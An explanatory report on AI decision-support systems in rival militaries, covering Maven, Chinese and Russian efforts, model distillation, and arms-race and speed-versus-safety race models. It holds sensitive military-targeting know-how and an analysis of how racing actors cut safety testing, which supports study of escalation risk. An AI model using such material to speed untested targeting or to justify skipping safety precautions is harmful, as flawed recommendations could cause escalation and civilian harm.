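# AI decision support on both sides: how parity between rival militaries affects the risk of escalation

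## What AI decision-support systems do and who has fielded them

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person makes. Such systems sort sensor data and intelligence reports, pick out possible targets, draft plans, and run simulated battles to compare them. Most of what the person deciding sees has already been filtered by the software. Autonomous weapons differ from these systems because they can choose and attack a target without a further human decision.

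Computers have helped with military command since at least the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE combined radar tracks on its operators' screens. Machine learning expanded what they could do. Programs that recognise objects in pictures came into military use in the later 2010s. Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and can answer questions or draft documents, followed from about 2023. The United States, China and Russia all want such tools for their commanders. If only one army has a good tool, it can hope to see more and decide sooner than its enemy. If both have equally good ones, neither can count on that advantage. Strategists disagree about whether this parity makes a crisis more or less likely to end in escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. The answer depends largely on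 what the software does and which armies actually use it.

### From sensor to commander

The best-documented AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, the US Defense Department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public account. It draws on public demonstrations, the manufacturer's papers and the interviews in journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video with software. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it.

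Drones and satellites were collecting far more imagery than analysts could review. An executive of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Marine colonel Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before these AI tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

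Maven combines drone video with satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Manson reported 179 separate data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The software puts them on one map, so if a drone films a truck that might be carrying a missile launcher, an officer can check whether an intercepted radio call places a launcher at the same spot. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system in March 2026 and said that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine systems a day for this, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

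A computer-vision model trained on millions of labelled pictures then tries to identify the truck and draws a box round it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a version that outlines possible targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The box is a statistical guess, which an analyst has to confirm or reject. The analyst may have little time for each one. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced image-recognition models for the programme, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which works out to one every three or four seconds.

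The officer adds the truck to a workflow with a few mouse clicks, and the software starts generating courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff compares when deciding how to carry out a mission. One plan might send a nearby aircraft and another might use a rocket battery. Maven proposes and ranks weapons within reach, and the officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, can order the strike from the same screen, and then watches the result through the same sensors.

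Stanley's demonstration leaves out war-gaming, which matters for anything larger than a single strike. Before recommending a plan, a staff normally plays out the candidates in a simulated conflict in which people or programs make decisions for the sides. Maven has begun to support this step too, though more loosely. Military Times reported on an exercise in Vicenza, Italy, where planners from the US Army's Southern European Task Force, Africa, worked through courses of action for a crisis. Teams moved pieces on maps as usual, and AI helped the planners search data, answer questions of doctrine and prototype simulations. They also considered how to carry on if an enemy cut the link to the servers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven was expanding from intelligence into modelling and simulation. The parts of the chain from raw pictures to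 a war-gamed and ranked plan therefore exist separately, and those used for targeting are the most mature.

Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help an analyst interpret what an adversary intends and develop possible courses of action. Inferring intent is much harder than labelling trucks, because photographs don't show intent and nobody has a large, reliable set of past intentions to train a model on. A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead recommends using software for the narrow questions it is suited to and relying on human judgement to assess the adversary's intent.

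Palantir connects these models to Maven through its own software layer. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents, and another offers interactive assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. Both have run on Anthropic's Claude. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No method is given for either figure, so both are best treated as an insider's impression.

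Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The public demonstrations fit that description. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) was less sure that it would last. The official said that an information-sharing platform generates targets for people to review, but that with a command-and-control platform a staff could start "doing targeting off of it", which the official called "a big deal".

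### Maven's users and status

Figures for the number of Maven users go out of date within months. In the latest official count, given on 22 September 2026, James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Lower figures still circulate, including "more than 20,000" from May 2025. CSIS combined that figure with Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months to estimate roughly 80,000 users.

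Counts of Maven users can include both daily users and people who opened an account once. The Marine Corps has given a narrower measure, reporting that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. A licence that took effect on 1 October lets every Marine command, including the reserves, open accounts, and the Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. Every combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations, also uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

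The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. His memo made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

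Two months after the deadline, the programme's status was unclear. On 24 November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, described a directive to make Maven a programme of record but did not report that the department had completed the change. The Pentagon had renamed the responsible office the Super Intelligence Office, under an order from President Trump that replaces "AI" with "SI" in government usage. The office had removed all but two of its leaders from its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven.

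It is harder to establish how much these systems improve decisions than how many people use them. The most striking measure that CSIS found comes from exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output and staffing, not how often the software was wrong or how often anybody noticed. Stanley's statement that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days also omits this information about errors.

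Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest obstacles, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven lacked computing capacity and formal training because it had not been a programme of record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider effort to connect its forces. These shortcomings matter in any comparison with a rival, because a good model is of little use to a commander without a working battle network, meaning the sensors, communications, processing, decision centres and weapons that work together in an operation.

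### American planning tools on trial

Maven is best at finding targets and helping to strike them. The Pentagon has turned to separate tools for planning whole campaigns, and these are at an earlier stage. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for a system called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it combines Scale AI's agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, with Anduril's Lattice software and language models from Microsoft. The intended users are Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, and European Command. They would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments, according to Defense One (2025).

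According to the contract announcement, which MeriTalk quoted, the agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". A planner would thus get a draft, see how it performs against a simulated opponent, and get a revised draft before a commander sees anything. Stanley's demonstration skipped this part of the chain.

By June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to try these tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, called this the exercise's first use of online AI tools. Thunderforge is therefore still a trial system. Most public information about it is contract language describing what it should be able to do, and a plan to use a tool in an exercise is weak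 evidence that planners would trust it in a war.

The U.S. Air Force has its own war-gaming tool, WarMatrix, which it showed at a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The game had more than 150 participants, including Pacific Air Forces leaders and allied planners. The service was judging its own product when its *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* called the event a significant step forward.

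In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Two of its projects directly concern decision support. Agent Network is for AI agents in battle management, from campaign planning to individual strikes, and Ender's Foundry is for AI-driven simulation. The memo is good evidence of the department's priorities and of where money will probably go, but it is much weaker evidence than Mazol's figures of what a staff officer can use today.

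The Pentagon has had trouble keeping the newest models in service. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but when CSIS wrote its account, it was unclear which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had depended on a single vendor and could not easily replace it, since each model takes a lot of work to integrate into classified systems.

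### China's requests for decision support

There is no public equivalent of Mazol's user count for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), so the best open evidence is what the army has tried to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The three CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger body of procurement documents, and the model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

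In some of these requests, PLA units sought decision-support software that gathers news, social media and business data and predicts social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including when and where they occur and how they are likely to develop. Another was for several large models that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. At least one was for a system to help operational commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad.

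Other requests were for help running operations. Units asked for automatic correlation of intelligence from many sources by target location, a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link reconnaissance with fire support, and simulations that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One system was to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage afterwards. Probasco and colleagues report no similar concentration on matching weapons to targets, the step for which Maven is best known. That could reflect a real difference in maturity, but it could equally be an effect of the sample, which contains no classified documents.

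Chinese and American priorities also differ in another way, the same researchers argue in a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. American work on decision support tends to centre on planning and managing forces. The PLA also wants to use AI to follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations and influence how adversaries see a situation. They think part of the motive is that China's leaders distrust their own officers' judgement.

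A request for a system does not show that the military fielded it. The vendor may fail, the unit may dislike what it gets, or a prototype may work only in the laboratory. Probasco and colleagues write that the documents do not show whether the proposals led to workable products or whether anyone adopted them, and that they have no information on technical quality or performance. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experimentation. Some requests may also be less advanced than they sound, since the Chinese term for "target detection" can refer to ordinary object recognition and a request for an "algorithm" may involve no AI. Outsiders will find the work hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the researchers, who consider them sensitive, do not cite individual documents. However, the requests may understate the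 military's capabilities because they exclude classified contracts, which probably cover the most capable systems.

Other evidence has the same weakness. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found Chinese work on real-time battlefield decision support that mirrors American efforts, but could not establish whether all the products existed. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a follow-up from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes another request, for a command-and-control system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would run on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The closest thing to a report of actual use is the *Foreign Affairs* article's statement that PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate virtual battlefields and model enemy behaviour. This suggests that simulation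 tools have reached some units, but not how many, or whether a commander would consult one in a crisis.

### Russia's command software

The evidence for Russia is thinner still. Since 2014, the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow has collected reports from across the armed forces, and officials have said that AI helps to analyse them. Airborne units share positions and pass orders through an automated command system called Andromeda-D. The Russian military uses "automated" for computerised command in general, so outsiders cannot infer from the word that the software learns from data or recommends anything. More recently, the defence ministry has spoken of Svod, a system meant to merge reconnaissance from many sources for commanders in the field.

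Nearly all of this rests on the ministry's own descriptions, with no published count of users and no demonstration as detailed as Stanley's. The data and habits Russia has gained from years of recent combat in Ukraine might make modest software more useful than it would be elsewhere, but that is a guess. On the public evidence, Russia has fielded digital command systems and says some of them use AI, but nobody outside can say with confidence that it has an equivalent of Maven.

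### Parity in models, in use and in belief

Claims that two armies have "the same" AI can refer to three kinds of parity. Parity in models means that rivals have AI models of about equal ability. Parity in use means that their AI is about equally valuable in operations, after accounting for data, networks, training and staff. Perceived parity means that each side believes the other's AI is about as good as its own, whether or not it is. Rivals can easily have one kind of parity without the others. For example, two armies could run the same downloadable language model, but one might lack a secure network to run it on and officers who know when to doubt it. In a crisis, a government acts on what it believes about its rival, and those beliefs may be years out of date.

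American and Chinese models are close in capability but not equal. Probasco and colleagues call China competitive in language models but say it trails at the frontier. This gap may hardly matter for much staff work, such as translating reports or labelling images, but it could matter more for the hardest tasks, such as planning against an opponent who adapts.

In actual use, though, the public evidence favours the United States. It has a platform with at least 100,000 users and has used it in a recent war. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the datasets that military AI needs, such as classified images of military platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. But the Pentagon advertises Maven and the PLA does not advertise its equivalents, so part of the apparent American lead may only reflect publicity. Probasco and colleagues also warn that better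 American models do not guarantee that the American military will deploy AI better than the Chinese military.

There are only hints of what each side believes about who is ahead, and they do not point to perceived parity. Feinberg's memo refers to the need to "maintain our data-driven decision advantage", which suggests he thinks the United States is ahead. Many Chinese procurement requests aim to offset American strengths at sea and in space, as one would expect if the Chinese military thought it was behind. Both hints fit a shared belief that the United States leads and that China could catch up. But they are weak evidence of what the two leaderships think, because Feinberg was arguing for a programme and the Chinese requests came from procurement offices.

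Parity in models between the United States and Russia looks unlikely, since Russian developers have not produced models near the frontier. Whether the two militaries are equal in their use of models is unknown, as is what either side believes about parity. Comparing China and Russia is less urgent because they are currently partners. China is well ahead in models, but outsiders cannot measure how either army uses them. The assumption that both sides are equally equipped is therefore plausible for the United States and China in the near future, but nobody has documented such parity today for any of the three pairs.

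### Kinds of escalation and of stability

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, and decision-support software affects each kind differently. Deliberate escalation occurs when a side takes a step that it knows its rival will see as escalatory, as when a government that is losing a naval war bombs the enemy's home ports to force a halt. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side taking it does not expect the rival to see it as escalatory. For example, a commander destroys what looks like an ordinary air-defence radar, but the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack and takes the strike as preparation for one. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended, as when a software fault sends a missile across a border.

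The policy brief from CSET describes how AI failure could lead to each of these kinds of escalation. Operations that use AI, or that interfere with an enemy's AI, could cause unforeseen failures and so escalate a conflict by accident. A system that is poorly secured, poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem could give decision-makers bad information and lead them to escalate inadvertently. A government that discovers its own AI has been compromised might doubt that its forces would work or survive, and escalate deliberately if war seemed imminent. These scenarios are based on reasoning rather than recorded cases, and they could occur even if only one side had the software.

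When both sides use these systems, one military's mistake can feed into the other's system. Suppose an American system misidentifies a Chinese exercise as preparation for an attack, and a commander moves ships in response. A Chinese system that tracks American ships would then accurately warn Beijing of the movement, even though an error caused it. The likelihood of this depends on how much weight people give the warnings and whether anyone asks why the ships moved.

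Two further terms describe the situation between rivals rather than any single act. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two states have it if each keeps its missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, because neither risks losing them by waiting. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build up further. Two states would have it if each could already deter the other and neither would gain from more weapons.

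Two rivals can have arms-race stability without crisis stability, or the reverse. The Georgetown researchers describe Washington and Beijing as ratcheting each other up in a cycle of technological change, which is a claim about arms-race stability. Even during such a race, both governments could still see every reason to hold their fire in a crisis. Two armies might also stop spending more on AI once they had equal systems, but be left with systems that reward whoever shoots first.

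## How rivals catch up and why the race continues

A military can get AI models close to the best in the world without developing them itself. It can download published models, train its own on a better model's answers, buy from civilian companies, steal, or study and copy how a rival uses its software. A military can match its rival's models fairly quickly in these ways, but learning to use them as well as the rival does takes longer. It is far from clear that either kind of parity would make a government stop racing.

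### Open weights, distillation and civilian suppliers

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, even offline, which suits an army that wants to use it on secret data. Once it has been downloaded, the developer cannot take it back. Closed models stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send their questions there.

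Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. In its latest estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from about three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, which counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically clear margin. If Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months.

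Open models may trail the leading ones by more than six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for an open model released in June. None of these figures covers campaign planning or targeting, so any estimate of the lag in those tasks is a guess.

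Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data, so the open-weight lag is also a measure of how far China is behind. The measure is rough because China also has unpublished models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Open weights matter even more for Russia, which has no frontier developer of its own, because a Russian military staff can download the same Chinese model that a PLA staff uses.

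Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a small model that can summarise computer code. The developer sends thousands of programs to a large model and trains the small model to produce summaries like the ones it returns. The developer needs only the large model's answers, so distillation works even when the large model's parameters are secret.

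PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, did almost exactly this, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Its researchers considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Sunny Cheung, a fellow there, said that the military scientists wanted the teacher model's reasoning steps, which are much harder to teach than right answers. A student model trained this way may also pick up some of the teacher's patterns of judgement, so two hostile staffs could end up getting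 similar advice.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. One wrong date does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the list. China has called the claims "unfounded accusations" and says that the whole industry uses distillation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

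People close to the matter disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for computing power. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who built a training set from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, warned that developers who relied too heavily on the method would depend on other people's breakthroughs. This matters for parity because distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but does much less to help it overtake.

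Civilian companies do most of this work, and armies buy the results. DeepSeek released a model in late December 2024 that rivalled the one behind ChatGPT. The security company Recorded Future found from military procurement records that Chinese contractors were taking up DeepSeek's technology by the end of February, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. Reuters found several PLA procurement documents that mention DeepSeek and one that mentions Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Their figure measures only speed, and the scenarios might have little to do with a real war.

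Espionage could close a gap faster than any of these routes, since a thief who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think spying would make any lead short-lived. The accusations of 2026 mostly concern the collection of outputs, but this can also involve theft. Anthropic says that some of those who distilled its models used fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen login credentials.

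### From a good model to a better staff

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told the site that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a tool that people trust in operations. To close that gap, an army needs clean data, secure places to run the software, clear rules about who may act on the output, and connections to older systems that weren't designed to work with it.

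Both militaries have trouble putting AI models to use. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives access to its models only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into equipment that must work after an enemy has cut the connection. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI for such conditions, but it is still at an early stage. In China, an intelligence agency that wants useful analysis from a model has to train it on secret reports without letting the secrets leak. Zoe Haver, who wrote the Recorded Future study, also told a newspaper that Chinese intelligence products often carry Communist Party ideology, and that a model trained on them would be biased in the same way.

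The claim that absorption takes years is a judgement from experience, and The Cipher Brief offers no measurements to support it. It is most convincing for an army's first system, because an army that already has a working platform can add a new model much sooner than a rival can build a platform. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude shows that even changing models takes effort. Estes also pointed out that slow absorption does not necessarily protect the side with the better models, because once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. A three-month lead in models could then disappear quickly.

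If this is right, the United States and China could have nearly equal models for years without parity in how they use them, and their governments might not notice. Because benchmark scores are public but staff work is secret, each side could conclude from the scores that the two militaries are level long before they are, or after the follower has moved ahead.

### How each side reads the other

The Chinese military press follows Maven closely. In October 2026, the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military advances its intelligent transformation with the Maven system"), which is available on its website, 中国军网. Zhang and Li called Maven standing infrastructure for joint command. Citing foreign media, they credited it with screening more than a thousand key targets in the strikes on Iran and cutting the time from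 detection to attack to minutes.

Zhang and Li also describe what they see as Maven's weaknesses. Jamming, dense cities and camouflage make its recognition less accurate. Storing secret data in one place creates a security risk. In intense fighting, the volume of output may overload commanders and slow their decisions. Allies' data laws also make it hard to share intelligence across borders. A Chinese planner could use this list to avoid the same faults in a Chinese system or to decide how to attack the American one. Zhang and Li recommend neither, and they never propose that China copy Maven. The article is good evidence that Chinese officers study American doctrine. The PLA's requests for similar software suggest that some imitate it, though two armies with the same problem might well develop the same kind of tool independently.

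American officials cite China in much the same way. In its annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and warned that the country wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, Hegseth said in his January strategy that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly.

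Trade policy has gone through the same cycle, and each government could describe its latest step as a reply to the other's. Washington began to ban exports of high-end chips in 2022. Chinese developers turned to distillation partly to make up for a shortage of computing power. American agencies then accused them of extracting capabilities on an industrial scale, and in November 2026 Washington said it would restrict chips further. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China had already promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations to "contain" it.

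International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe. AI decision support is prone to this problem because software that sorts satellite pictures to give early warning of an attack can also pick targets for one. An outsider who sees only the contract or the number of users can't tell which use its owner intends.

### Whether the race stops at parity

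Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who drove ambulances in the First World War, produced the classic mathematical account of this kind of loop. He described two rivals with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one side's level of armament, y is the other's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x grows. The term ky is the first side's reaction to its rival's arms, with k measuring the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is the slowing effect of cost, which increases with the size of the arsenal. The constant g represents grievance or ambition, which would lead the side to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The constants l, b and h are the other side's equivalents of k, a and g.

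If a = b = 1, g = h = 1, and both sides react mildly, with k = l = 0.5, both settle at an armament level of 2. There, each side's fear adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, its grievance adds another 1, and cost takes away 2, so neither side's armament changes. If k and l rise to 1.2, each side's armament grows at 1.2 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.4 at a level of 2, and at 3 at a level of 10. Each side's growth gives the other more to react to, so they never settle. In general, the two sides settle if kl is smaller than ab, meaning that cost restrains them more than fear drives them.

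Parity does not stop the arms race in this runaway case. If one side starts at 3 and the other at 1, with k = l = 1.2, they are almost level after two units of time, at about 5.4 each, and both are still climbing. The weaker side catches up because it faces the larger threat and has the smaller arsenal to pay for. Both keep building once they are level because each reacts to the other's entire arsenal.

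The result changes if governments react only to the gap between them. The fear term ky then becomes k(y − x), with the same change for the other side, so fear is zero at parity. With the same costs and grievances as before, both sides settle at 1, however strongly they react to a gap. Whether the race stops at parity therefore depends on what governments want. A government content with equality can stop there, but one that insists on a lead cannot, and two rivals cannot both be ahead. The Pentagon says it aims to maintain its "decision advantage", which means keeping a lead.

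Richardson's equations leave out a great deal. The rivals react mechanically, whereas a real military staff would first ask what the other side will do next. Their levels of fear and grievance stay fixed, though an election or a summit might change them. The equations also assume that each side can see how much the other has. Battleships can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", so governments react to estimates. The equations also omit copying. With open weights and distillation, one side's progress frightens the other and also supplies it with better models, which makes a lasting lead harder to keep. Finally, the equations describe the growth of arsenals but not their use, so a runaway race in Richardson's sense means poor arms-race stability but doesn't determine whether crisis stability is poor too.

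### Trading safety for speed

A race may be dangerous even if neither side means to attack, because both may field software before testing it properly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the tradeoff between speed and safety. Their model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they said it could also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

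Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 0 therefore does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

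Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead by a gap Δ. The follower can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ lower than the leader's, which leaves it a chance of success of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To keep the follower from trying, the leader has to keep its own safety no higher than Δ/e.

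The model's main result on parity is that the risk of disaster rises as the leader's gap shrinks. Under this formula, a leader with a gap of 0.8 at full enmity can maintain a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20 percent. With a gap of 0.1, the risk is 90 percent. At exact parity, the winner takes no precautions. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and at e = 0.5 a gap of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

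The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams. A high μ means capability counts for more than risk-taking.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
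| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team in that position chooses a moderate level of safety and keeps to it, while a team that knows the race is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or to know their rivals' as well depends on the other parameters. Adding a third team raises the risk both when no team knows any capabilities and when every team knows all of them, which is a concern for a competition between the United States, China and Russia.

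For decision-support software, "safety" in the model corresponds to testing, and "disaster" to an escalation caused by the software's bad warning or recommendation. The model fits only partly, because it has a single prize and the race ends when somebody takes it, whereas armies release new versions of their software for decades and a late starter still gets some benefit. In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for everybody. That would be true of a false alarm that led to nuclear war, but software that sent an army's aircraft to the wrong place would mostly harm the army that bought it and help its enemy, which gives that army a selfish reason to test. Testing may not even slow an army down much in the end, because officers are slow to rely on tools they do not trust.

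Hegseth's view that moving slowly is riskier than moving imperfectly is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would expect from a leader who thinks the follower is near. He was stating priorities, which does not prove that anybody skipped a test. The leader's belief about how close the follower is also matters in this mechanism, so reports of a four-month lag could lead to less testing even if the rival's staffs are years behind.

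### A lead or a balance

Many American officials and technologists think the remedy is to stay ahead. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, computer scientist Elbaum (2026) writes that "military predominance is a derivative of AI model supremacy". He wants the Pentagon to place liaisons in the leading AI companies and to get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. Elbaum is arguing for an advantage in war and does not claim that the advantage would prevent one. That claim requires the further premise that a government that expects to lose will not start a war.

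Others describe the stakes more broadly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay on superintelligence was reportedly read in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States should "avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose". They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to get there first could lead it to start. A large lead could be dangerous in itself, since states have sometimes attacked rivals they feared were about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that AI would provoke such an attack soon, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science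 fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

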